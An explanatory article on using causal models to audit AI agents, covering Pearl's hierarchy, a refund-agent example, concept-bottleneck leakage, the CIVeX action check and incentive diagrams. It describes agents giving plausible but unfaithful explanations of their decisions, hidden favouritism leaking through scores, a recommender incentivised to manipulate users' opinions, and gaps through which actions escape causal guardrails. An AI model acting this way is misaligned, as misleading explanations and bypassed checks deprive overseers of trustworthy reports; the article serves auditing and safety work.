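# Causal reasoning in AI systems and whether auditable causal models make agent decisions transparent

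## What is a causal model, and what could one show about an agent?

A causal model describes a system in a way that lets people work out what would change if they altered one part of it. A table of correlations may show that people who carry lighters get more lung cancer, but it cannot show whether taking the lighters away would help. Causal models go back to the 1920s, when the geneticist Sewall Wright used them to study heredity in guinea pigs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them most of their present mathematical form from the 1990s on.

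Causal models have two uses in artificial intelligence. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions (such as tool calls) to carry out a task, can use a causal model to choose what to do. The people who check the agent can use one to explain afterwards why it acted as it did. The second use is appealing because the network inside a modern agent consists of billions of numbers, while a causal model may fit on a page. Most of the difficulty is in establishing whether the causal model describes the agent correctly.

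### Variables, equations and outside factors

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as a package of four things:

- U, the background variables, whose values come from outside the model
- V, the variables whose values the model accounts for
- F, a set of functions, one for each variable in V
- P(U), a probability distribution over the outside factors

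Each function has the form vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where a variable's value (vᵢ) depends on its direct causes within the model (its "parents", paᵢ) and on any outside factors that affect it (uᵢ). Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* compares this one-way dependence to an assignment statement in a computer program. If X ← Y + U, then changing Y changes X, but setting X by hand does not change Y. Most work also assumes that there are no loops, so the values of the outside factors determine every other variable in turn.

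A dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues has all the parts of a causal model. Someone rolls two dice, U₁ and U₂, and the onlookers learn only the sum, X ← U₁ + U₂, and the difference, Y ← U₁ − U₂. The difference is zero one time in six. An onlooker who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference must be zero. If a scorekeeper instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is still zero only one time in six.

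The false report is an intervention, written do(X = 2). To compute its effect, we replace the equation for X with X = 2 and leave every other equation unchanged.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, seeing, concerns what we can infer from one observation about another. The second, doing, concerns what would happen if we set a variable to a particular value. The third, imagining, concerns what would have happened in a past case had something been different, and the answer is called a counterfactual. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the last two levels by time, since questions about interventions typically concern the future and counterfactual questions concern the past.

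The levels can give opposite answers about the same drug. In an invented population from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps them and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people have in this population. Because the drug goes mostly to people it helps, 74% of those who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, which makes the drug look effective. But if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would.

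One counterfactual question about this population is whether the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. Answering it takes three steps, which *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the likely outside factors from what happened. An untreated patient who died, for example, almost certainly had no resistance. The action step sets the drug to "taken". Prediction runs the equations again with the same outside factors, and about 2% of these patients survive. No experiment could have measured that figure, because these patients had already died without the drug.

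Bareinboim and colleagues prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem: for almost every structural causal model, the facts at one level leave some questions at the next level unanswered. In one of their examples, treatment and recovery are independent in the data, and each occurs half the time. Two models fit these data equally well, but the treatment does nothing in one, while in the other treating everyone raises the recovery rate from a half to three quarters. Another example, one level up, has two models in which even a perfect randomised trial would find no effect. In one, a patient who took the treatment and died would have died without it, and in the other that patient would certainly have lived. Drawing a causal claim from data therefore requires the right kind of experiment or an assumption from outside the data.

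An auditor usually wants to know what caused one particular event, and philosophers call this the event's actual cause. Lawyers use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a stock example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet she plainly broke it. Halpern and Pearl's definition sets three conditions. Cause and effect must both have happened. The cause must contain nothing superfluous, so lighting a match may cause a fire, but lighting a match and sneezing does not. And the effect must depend on the cause in some permitted set of circumstances. It is hard to decide which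 circumstances to permit. Halpern's later version lets the analyst hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. *What caused what?* (2017) notes that there are counterexamples to the earlier versions, although people still use the Halpern-Pearl definition as the standard of comparison. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

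### A refund agent with 100 logged cases

Suppose an online shop has an agent that decides on refund requests. Its log holds 100 cases. In 40, the parcel came late, the customer wrote an angry message, and the agent gave a refund. In the other 60, the parcel came on time, the message was calm, and the agent refused. Did the agent base its decisions on when the parcel came, the tone of the message, or both?

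Two candidates are "refund if late" and "refund if angry". Each is a small structural causal model with a single equation for the refund, and each reproduces all 100 decisions. Neither better statistics nor another ten thousand cases of the same kind would help to choose between them, because lateness and anger always occur together in this log. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a good comparison for this situation, in which two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look alike and weigh the same, and only a magnet can tell them apart.

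The auditor can use an intervention to test whether the agent bases refunds on lateness or anger. The auditor rewrites the 40 angry messages in a calm tone, leaves the delivery records unchanged, and gives the cases to the agent again. The agent will grant all 40 refunds if it goes by lateness and none if it goes by anger.

The rules "refund if late or angry" and "refund only if late and angry" also fit the log. To tell all four rules apart, the auditor also needs to make the opposite edit, changing the 60 calm messages to angry ones.

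| Rule | Logged decisions reproduced | Refunds after calming the 40 angry messages | Refunds after making the 60 calm messages angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund if late | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Refund if angry | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Refund if late or angry | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Refund only if late and angry | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The "late or angry" rule raises the same problem as the Suzy and Billy example. In any of the 40 refunded cases, the agent still refunds if the message is made calm but the parcel stays late, or if the parcel is made punctual but the message stays angry. An auditor who changed one thing at a time in these cases would conclude that neither lateness nor anger mattered, although together they account for every refund. Halpern and Pearl count both matches as causes in a similar case, where two arsonists start a forest fire that either could have started alone.

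All this assumes an edit that changes only the message's tone, which is hard to make in practice. An angry message may be longer than a calm one, or it may mention the delay ("three days late!!"), and the person who rewrites it may remove that mention along with the exclamation marks. If refunds then fell, nobody could tell whether the change in tone or the missing mention was responsible.

The refund log resembles a well-known case in imitation learning, which trains a policy (the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action) to copy an expert. Suppose the expert is a driver whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. According to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), a copied policy may rely on such a light and still make few errors on the demonstrations, including those held back from training. It goes wrong when it has to drive, because the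 light now depends on its own earlier actions instead of the expert's. In the version in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), covering the light makes the policy much better, even though it then has less information. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a more systematic remedy, which is to learn policies for many candidate causal graphs and then use targeted interventions to find the correct one. The auditor does roughly the same with the rewritten messages. The survey also reports that robots trained on people's preferences between pairs of trajectories picked up the wrong causes in three different tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons.

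### The world, the policy and the network

A causal model in an audit may describe any of three things, and people slide between them easily.

A causal model may describe the world in which the agent acts. In the shop's world, late parcels make customers angry, whichever rule the agent follows. If a courier strike delays a thousand parcels, customers write angry messages and refunds go up under both the lateness rule and the anger rule. Under the anger rule, "late deliveries cause refunds" is true because lateness makes customers angry, but an auditor who took it as an account of what the agent responds to would be wrong. Delaying parcels is an intervention on the world, whereas learning about the policy requires changing the agent's inputs one at a time while holding the others fixed.

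The same confusion also appears in the technical literature on Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. One version breaks the correlations between inputs, as an intervention would. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that this version gives credit only to features the model uses. The other version preserves the correlations in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice between them depends on the application.

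The refund agent refunds 40% of cases overall, so a single refund leaves 0.6 to explain. If the agent bases its decisions on anger, the interventional version assigns the whole 0.6 to anger and nothing to lateness. The observational version assigns 0.3 to each, and would do the same if the agent used lateness instead. That may be acceptable for studying late parcels and refunds, but it is useless for auditing the agent.

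*Statistics and explainability* (2024) recommends understanding the process that generated the data before examining the black box, partly because the explanation of one may differ from the explanation of the other. For example, an auditor who knows that lateness produces anger also knows that the log is likely to make a rule based on lateness hard to tell apart from one based on anger.

The third thing is the computation inside the network. Suppose the edits have confirmed the rule "refund if angry". The network might be responding to hostile tone in general, or only to capital letters and a dozen swear words. Both mechanisms produce the same decisions in every case tried so far, but they would produce different ones for a customer who threatens legal action in coldly polite language. A model of the policy can therefore be right about every case tested without showing which mechanism the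 network uses.

The inference fails in the other direction too. An engineer might be able to tell from the network's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) whether a message is angry, even if the agent refunds strictly by lateness, because the network reads the message either way. Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's levels to this sort of claim, using a language model's refusals of requests as their example. If one can predict refusal from a layer's activations, one may conclude only that refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, one may conclude that intervening there has an effect under the conditions tested, but not that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model.

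### Faithful, convincing and auditable explanations

Suppose now that a customer asks why the refund came through and the agent replies that the parcel was late. The answer is polite and it matches the shop's written rules. The parcel really was late. If the agent goes by anger, the answer is also false as an account of the decision, and nothing in its wording gives that away. (Whether the reasoning that an agent writes out before it acts has any influence on the action is a question for experiments.)

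*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the decision. The paper considers an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to be possibly the worst case. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

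Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help people work better without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise treat the label "inherently interpretable" as only a claim until someone has tested it.

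A common test of whether an explanation is faithful is fidelity, the share of the original model's decisions that the explanation reproduces. But incompatible rules can have the same fidelity, as in the refund log, where two of them score 100%. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such measures to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is false for the log alone. It becomes more believable as the range of cases widens to include the rewritten ones, though two networks could agree on every possible input and still compute the answer differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, that the verdicts can vary across tasks and models, and that validation remains an open problem.

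It helps to grade how accurate an explanation is rather than simply accept or reject it. If 36 of the 40 calmed messages led to refunds, "refund if late" would be wrong as an exact rule but still a decent description of those cases. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for this kind of grading because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out and will therefore fail on some input.

An auditable causal model, as meant here, is one that an outsider can inspect, test and find wrong. The last condition is most often missing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a check be able to refute the explanation, since a check that cannot fail would accept nearly anything. The paper describes a finding that some explanation methods produced the same output even after researchers had randomised the model's weights, so those methods explained nothing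 about the model. "The agent considers all the circumstances of the case" has the same defect, because no pattern of refunds could contradict it. "Refund if late", however, predicts 40 refunds when the messages turn calm, and anyone with access to the agent can check that number.

Auditability therefore requires access, because an outsider who has only the log can inspect the rule but cannot try it on a case that the log does not contain. The outsider must also be free to dispute the choice of variables. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, every causal claim is relative to a model, and only the variables that the model accounts for can count as causes. They see this as a strength because it shifts the debate to which model is better, but it also means that an audit can miss a cause the model omits. If the agent favours customers who spend a lot, but the shop's model has variables only for lateness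 and tone, no analysis within that model can identify spending as the cause of a refund.

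## How are causal models built into agents that make decisions?

Causal models become part of an agent or its design in four main ways. A causal model can compute the agent's decisions, or it can check actions that a language model proposes. It can also form inside a network during training, without anyone writing it down. Finally, designers can draw a causal model before they build the agent, to see what behaviour the agent's objective will reward.

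In each case an auditor needs to know whether any input can affect the action without passing through the model that people can inspect. If the customer's whole account history also goes straight into the network that picks the action, the shop's model of lateness and tone may have no effect on a refund, even if it is correct in every detail.

### Computing the decision from a causal model

An influence diagram is a causal graph with two extra kinds of node: decision nodes, which the agent sets, and a utility node, which scores the outcome. Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, describes how a program gets a recommendation out of one. It sets the decision node to one of the available actions, works out how the probabilities of everything downstream change, and calculates the average score. It repeats this for each action and picks the action with the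 highest average, which is called its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes and U(o) is how much each is worth. The do() changes the decision in the invented drug population from Bareinboim and colleagues. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, giving the drug to everyone has an expected utility of 0.25 and giving it to nobody has 0.40, so the program withholds it. A program that left out the do() and used the survival rates in the records would compare 0.74 with 0.32 and give everyone the drug, causing 15 more deaths per hundred people than withholding it.

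The program can also compare rules that use information about the patient. If an arrow runs from blood pressure into the decision node, one such rule is to treat only patients with high blood pressure. This rule does better than the other two because it gives the drug only to resistant people.

Cox's main example is an advertising budget. The data record a company's sales and its spending on YouTube, Facebook and newspaper advertisements. Four algorithms that learn causal graphs from data all produced graphs in which sales depend on YouTube and Facebook but not on newspapers. Advertising on either channel also raised sales more when there was plenty of advertising on the other. Given the budget and the prices, the program finds the affordable mix with the highest predicted sales. The choice is easy to explain because moving money from either channel to the other lowers predicted sales. If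 Facebook raises its prices, the program can recalculate without new sales data.

Cox argues that any rational explanation of a recommended decision needs a causal model, a statement of preferences and a list of the available choices. Most users won't follow the optimisation algorithm, but they can check its inputs and try to find a better option. This seems right, and it is the most favourable situation for an auditor. If the agent carries out whatever the calculation recommends, its decisions can't bypass the model.

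The causal model may still be doubtful or hard to read. Cox estimated the link between advertising and sales once with a support vector machine (a machine-learning method whose fitted formula is hard to interpret) and once with a regression, and got somewhat different recommendations. The graph can also be wrong. On a dataset of family heights, two of the four algorithms drew an arrow from the father's height to the child's, and the other two drew the reverse. All four drew the arrow correctly once Cox specified that the child's height could be an effect but not a cause. Cox therefore wants advisory systems to disclose whether their causal model is validated, assumed, or uncertain.

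When nobody can write the causal model by hand, the agent can try to learn it. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested a planner that simulates each candidate action for three steps, discards those that lead to an unsafe state, and picks the most useful of the rest. If none is left, it does nothing and defers. The simulator learns a causal graph with a small network for each variable. When an action sets a variable, it replaces that variable's network. All the tests used artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables, where Madapathi knew the true graph, and none involved a language model.

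An agent can learn what its actions do from ordinary logs if it sees the whole state and nothing hidden affects both its action and the outcome, so it isn't obvious that causal structure should help here. Madapathi expected causal structure to help when the agent considers new combinations of actions, because the agent can then combine mechanisms it learned separately.

The results mostly support this. Madapathi scored unsafe actions on a scale where 0 is a planner that simulates the true system and 1 is a planner that assumes nothing will change. On the 10-variable systems, the causal planner scored 0.25 and the best unstructured model scored 0.31, a difference small enough to be noise. When actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training, the scores were 0.18 and 0.28. On the 20-variable systems, they were 0.41 and 0.53. The causal planner recovered every arrow correctly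 in all 15 runs on the smaller systems, but it still performed much worse than the planner that knew the true equations.

The paper also withdraws its first version's claim of 36 times fewer safety violations than a standard network. In every run of that version, the supposedly causal model had learned a graph with no arrows. The task had only tested whether a model had learned that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. This is a warning for auditors that a design can be called "causal" and have impressive safety numbers even though its causal graph contributes nothing.

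### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Madapathi's planner did well only when its graph used the observed variables. In another version, a network first compressed the observations into hidden factors, and the planner learned a graph over those. An action on the third variable then changed the third factor, but nothing in training forced that factor to represent that variable, so an auditor reading the graph would see nodes with the wrong labels. This version scored 0.68 on the 10-variable systems, worse than every unstructured model.

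Concept bottleneck models are meant to avoid this. Such a model first estimates concepts that people have named, such as "the parcel was late" and "the message is angry". It learns to match the labels that people gave to each concept. By design, it then computes its decision from those estimates alone.

In practice the estimates are usually scores between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the network gives late parcels a lateness score of 0.93 if the customer spends a lot and 0.91 if not, and the second stage pays a refund when the score is above 0.92. Both scores correctly indicate that the parcel was late, but the agent favours big spenders, and its explanation ("late: 93%") hides this. Researchers call this problem leakage.

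Leakage, where a score carries information other than what it is supposed to represent, can be measured. For example, suppose 50 of 100 parcels were late, 25 of the late ones went to big spenders, and only those 25 customers got refunds. Someone who knew only whether each parcel was late could predict at most 75 of the 100 decisions, which are the 50 refusals for punctual parcels and half of the decisions for late ones. If the second stage gets all 100 right from the lateness score, the score must contain other information, and the gap of 25 cases shows how much that information matters.

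Rounding every score to yes or no would close this gap. A network could still mark a big spender's on-time parcel as late, but an auditor could catch that by comparing the answers with the delivery records. A company's claim to offer "auditable causal decisions" is unverified until outsiders can run tests like these on the product.

### Checking a language model's actions against a graph

Most current agents choose their actions with a language model, and nobody can write out its decision rule as an influence diagram. A more modest approach lets the language model propose any action, then runs a causal check on the proposal before the agent acts on it.

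*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a check of this kind. Suppose an agent is considering adding an index to a database, which usually makes searches faster. In the logs, databases with the index are faster, but busy databases may be more likely to have one, and how busy a database is also affects its speed. A factor like this, which influences both the action and the outcome, is called a confounder. CIVeX takes a causal graph that people committed to beforehand and uses it to work out whether the action's true effect can be determined from the logs.

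In Rovai's worked example, the graph contains two confounders, the volume of queries and the volume of writes, and the logs record both. CIVeX can therefore compare databases with similar volumes, and it estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds. The lower end of the confidence interval, 2.85 milliseconds, is above zero and the cost is within the limit, so the action may go ahead. CIVeX issues a certificate with the graph, the argument, the estimate, the lower bound and a fingerprint of the data, which an auditor can use to repeat the calculation.

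If the lower bound is below zero, CIVeX rejects the action. If the graph includes a confounder that the logs don't record, the effect can't be calculated from the logs. In that case, CIVeX requests an experiment if the action uses few resources and is reversible, and otherwise abstains.

Rovai tested the check on 1,890 simulated actions in six kinds of workflow, such as restarting services and deleting old logs. The score rewards good actions and correct refusals, penalises harmful actions in full, and penalises missed opportunities at 30% of their value. In the harder half of the benchmark, a hidden confounder makes harmful actions look good in the logs and good actions look harmful.

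| Method | Harmful actions executed, mild confounding | Score, mild confounding | Harmful actions executed, severe confounding | Score, severe confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of effects | 0.0% | 2.90 | 0.0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0.0% | 2.29 | 0.0% | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted to apply the same test | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0.0% | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, same prompt | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |
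| Simple policy gate that ignores the graph | 0.0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| Refusing everything | 0.0% | 1.43 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

The causal check is worth using only when confounding is severe. Under mild confounding, the simple gate made no mistakes, while CIVeX missed about two fifths of the good actions. The two language models had the same graph and data as CIVeX and did fairly well. But language models make errors in causal inference, and prompting them to follow a rule doesn't guarantee that they will.

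Under severe confounding, CIVeX did better than refusing every action only because it could run experiments. When Rovai switched the experiments off, CIVeX executed nothing and scored 0.99. The benchmark supplies each experiment as an ideal randomised trial at almost no cost, which few companies could do with a live database. The results also come from a preprint by Rovai alone, who designed the benchmark, and no live agent proposed the actions.

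Rovai proves that the chance of executing a harmful action is at most 5%, but the proof assumes that the committed graph is correct. One test in the paper replaced known confounders in the graph with a marker for an unrecorded one, so the graph was incomplete but marked as such. CIVeX still executed no harmful actions, but the share of all actions that it correctly executed fell from 32.4% to 17.9%. A graph with unmarked errors is more dangerous. Rovai (2026) found in *Who Verifies the Graph?* that CIVeX could then approve harmful actions and issue certificates that were valid by its own rules.

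So a certificate proves that the conclusion follows from the graph, but the graph itself needs separate evidence. Rovai suggests getting the graph from domain experts, testing it against experiments that weren't used to build it, and keeping signed versions so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

Even if the graph is correct, the certificate gives grounds for permitting an action but doesn't explain why the language model proposed that action instead of another. If a refund and a voucher both passed the check, the shop's agent might pick the refund because the customer swore at it. CIVeX also lets a tool call run without causal analysis if the call is classified as only an observation or calculation, so a misclassified action would run unchecked.

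### Causal models that agents learn implicitly

Many capable agents are built without a causal model. Two papers from Google DeepMind prove that, under certain conditions, a good enough agent must have learned one.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients but still has to judge their risks well, which requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

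The theorem covers changes to one variable at a time, such as fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount, and random mixtures of such changes. If an agent chooses optimally under all of them, its choices alone are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility. This holds for almost all environments; the exceptions have finely tuned parameters.

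A simple example shows how an agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent guesses whether a parcel will be late and scores 1 if it is right. Parcels are normally late with probability p, which the auditor doesn't know. The auditor tells the agent that, with probability q, a strike will delay the parcel for certain, and that otherwise everything will run as usual. The chance of lateness is now q + (1 − q)p. As the auditor raises q, an optimal agent switches its guess from "on time" to "late" when this chance passes one half. If the switch comes at q = 0.375, the auditor can calculate that p is 0.2 without inspecting any parcels or the agent's network.

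The same method can find causal arrows. The auditor has the agent guess whether the customer's message will be angry, finds the switching point, and repeats the test with all parcels forced to arrive on time. If the switching point moves, lateness affects anger. Richens and Everitt's proof uses a similar approach and covers variables the agent never observes directly.

Real agents are not optimal, so a second theorem allows for regret, the utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The recovered model is then approximate. When regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, a third theorem shows that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

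These theorems assume that an agent's decision doesn't change the part of the environment that determines its score. That assumption fits systems that classify or predict, but it excludes many agents, such as those that delete files or issue refunds. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to these agents, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that act on their environment. The environment must have a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and its rules must not change over time. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. On each goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The agent's policy then determines every transition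 probability P, meaning the chance that a given action in one state leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on goals of up to 101 steps, the formula gives an error of at most 0.1 for a transition with a probability of 0.5. Even mediocre performance on long tasks therefore requires a fairly accurate model. But for a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The theorem therefore doesn't require such an agent to know anything useful about rare events, including many serious accidents.

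The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues, since a competent agent tends to choose the one it is more likely to achieve. Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was low even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. They also prove that agents concerned only with the next step need no such model.

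Richens and Everitt conclude that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller, which goes further than the theorems do. The policy contains the model only in the sense that someone could calculate it from the agent's answers to a large number of well-chosen questions. Even the small simulated environment has 2,000 transition probabilities (20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible next states). To ask the questions, an auditor needs a list of variables or states, which nobody has for an agent with access to a company's email. The auditor must also be able to describe each change or goal to the agent in a form that it can process.

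Even a successful extraction would give a model of the world, but the auditor wants a model of the agent's policy. An auditor who also knew the agent's goal, and knew that the agent pursued it almost perfectly, could predict many of its actions from the world model. However, Richens and colleagues recover the environment's true dynamics, which may differ from whatever the agent relies on. They say explicitly that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also doesn't locate the model in the network, so it is hard even to ask whether some path through the network bypasses it.

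### Scientist AI

If capable agents need world models that are hard to extract, one response is to build a world model without an agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in 2025. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, including theories about causes, and assign a probability to each. Another part would answer questions by weighing what the theories imply. The system would have no goals of its own. It could help with research and also act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that another agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the probability was too high.

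As a guardrail, this system would resemble CIVeX on a far larger scale, but it would weigh many theories, whereas CIVeX relies on a single committed graph in Rovai's tests. A single wrong graph would affect it less, but it would still judge actions without explaining why the other agent proposed them. The theories people can inspect also may not fully account for the system's answers. Working out exactly what a large set of theories implies takes too much computation, so the plan relies on neural networks that learn to approximate the result. A network could give a confident answer that the theories don't support, and people reading the theories would not see the error. They would need to test the answers against the theories, much as they test a concept bottleneck for leakage.

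Richens and colleagues call proposals of this type passive oracles and identify a major obstacle. Agents trained without an explicit model are likely to become capable faster than anyone can learn accurate models of the complicated settings they work in. The guardrail would then have less information about the situation than the agent it was guarding against. Richens and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by extracting world models from the capable agents themselves, but nobody has done that outside small simulated environments.

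### Drawing an agent's incentives

Designers can also use causal models before there is any agent to inspect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take the influence diagram, which people developed to help them make decisions, and use it to predict what a trained system will have reason to do. The diagram shows the system's decision, what it observes, what it is rewarded for, and how these connect. (Action influence models, which explain the actions of an agent that already exists, put a similar graph to another use.)

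In one hypothetical example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and that quality affects the grade. Gender has no effect on grades. The designers want to know whether the most accurate predictor would treat applicants differently by race or gender.

Everitt and colleagues use a causal diagram to check whether a system that predicts applicants' grades has an incentive to respond to sensitive attributes such as race. They first delete the arrows from any observation that can't help the prediction. This removes the arrow from gender, which carries no information about grades in their example. They then look for a path of arrows from each sensitive attribute to the prediction. Race still has one, through the high school, so the system may have a "response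 incentive" on race even though it never sees anyone's race. Where such an incentive exists, every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, meaning that some applicants would have received a different prediction if their race had been different. The remedy in this example is to withhold the school's name from the system.

The other example is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. Everitt and colleagues show that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Opinions lie on such a path, so the program might learn to stir up users' emotions, because emotional users may be easier to predict. Designers can remove the path by rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from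 the user's original opinions, so that changing the user's opinions does not increase the reward.

The same check would be useful for the refund agent. If the shop trains it to maximise customers' later ratings, the causal diagram has a path from the refund through the customer's mood to the reward. A designer could see from this path that the agent may learn to give angry customers refunds to calm them down, regardless of the shop's rules on late parcels.

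These tests let designers rule out an incentive without measuring anything, because if the diagram lacks the required path, no numbers attached to it can produce the incentive. If the path is present, some numbers will produce the incentive, but that doesn't prove it exists in the designers' particular system, and the diagram can't show whether it would be strong or weak. The results cover only a single decision, although that decision may be the choice of a whole policy. They also depend on the designers having drawn the arrows correctly. If gender did affect grades in some way that the university had overlooked, the diagram would give false reassurance.

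The agent doesn't use a diagram like this to compute its decisions, so the diagram can't serve as a record of why it acted. The diagram describes what an optimal policy would do, and training often produces a policy that isn't optimal. The grade predictor has no incentive to respond to gender, but it receives gender as an input, so a badly trained version might still use it. To check, the university would have to change the gender on some applications and run the predictor again.

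## Can language models reason about cause and effect?

A language model can now help draw the arrows in a causal model. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) includes a prompt that describes the language model as an expert in causal discovery and lists the names and descriptions of some variables. For each pair, the model can answer that the first causes the second, the second causes the first, neither causes the other, or it doesn't know. A language model may also give a less formal causal explanation, such as when a manager asks it why refunds rose last month. An auditor needs to know how far to trust the graph or explanation.

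Causal reasoning takes three abilities, and a model may have one without the others. The first is recalling causal relations that people have already written down, such as that smoking causes cancer. The second is inferring causal structure from data, or from a description of which variables are correlated. The third is calculating the effect of an intervention or the answer to a counterfactual question, once the model has the structure and the numbers.

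### A confounding problem

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same illness. Half have a severe case. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| 500 mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

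Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones (58% against 72%), even though the treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both severity groups. Severity is a confounder because it makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely. The overall recovery rate is lower for treated patients because most of them had poor prospects to begin with.

To find the effect of treating everyone, we take the recovery rate in each group and weight it by the group's share of all patients:

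P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(don't treat)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

Treatment therefore raises recovery from 60% to 70%.

This calculation is only right if severity comes before treatment. Suppose instead that "severe" describes a reaction that sets in a day after the doctors decide. The table stays the same, but the treatment raises the chance of a severe reaction from 20% to 80%. If nothing else influences both treatment and recovery, the raw totals are the right comparison, and treatment lowers the recovery rate from 72% to 58%. Reversing the arrow between severity and treatment therefore changes the conclusion from "the drug helps" to "the drug harms". An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would accept either answer, so a language model that supplies the arrow has a large influence on the conclusion.

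### The causal parrots dispute

The early debate was about whether language models reasoned about cause and effect or recalled it. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues published an optimistic account of causal reasoning in language models. One test under discussion was the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which asks which variable is the cause in each of 108 pairs, such as altitude and temperature. The collection includes measurements, but the language models saw only the variables' names.

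Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, replied that high accuracy on these pairs doesn't imply that a model can do causal inference. A researcher can analyse measurements from many towns to discover that altitude affects temperature, but a language model can get the same answer from an encyclopedia article. Zečević and colleagues also pointed out that the compilers of the collection do not guarantee that its answers are correct. One pair consists of the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk.

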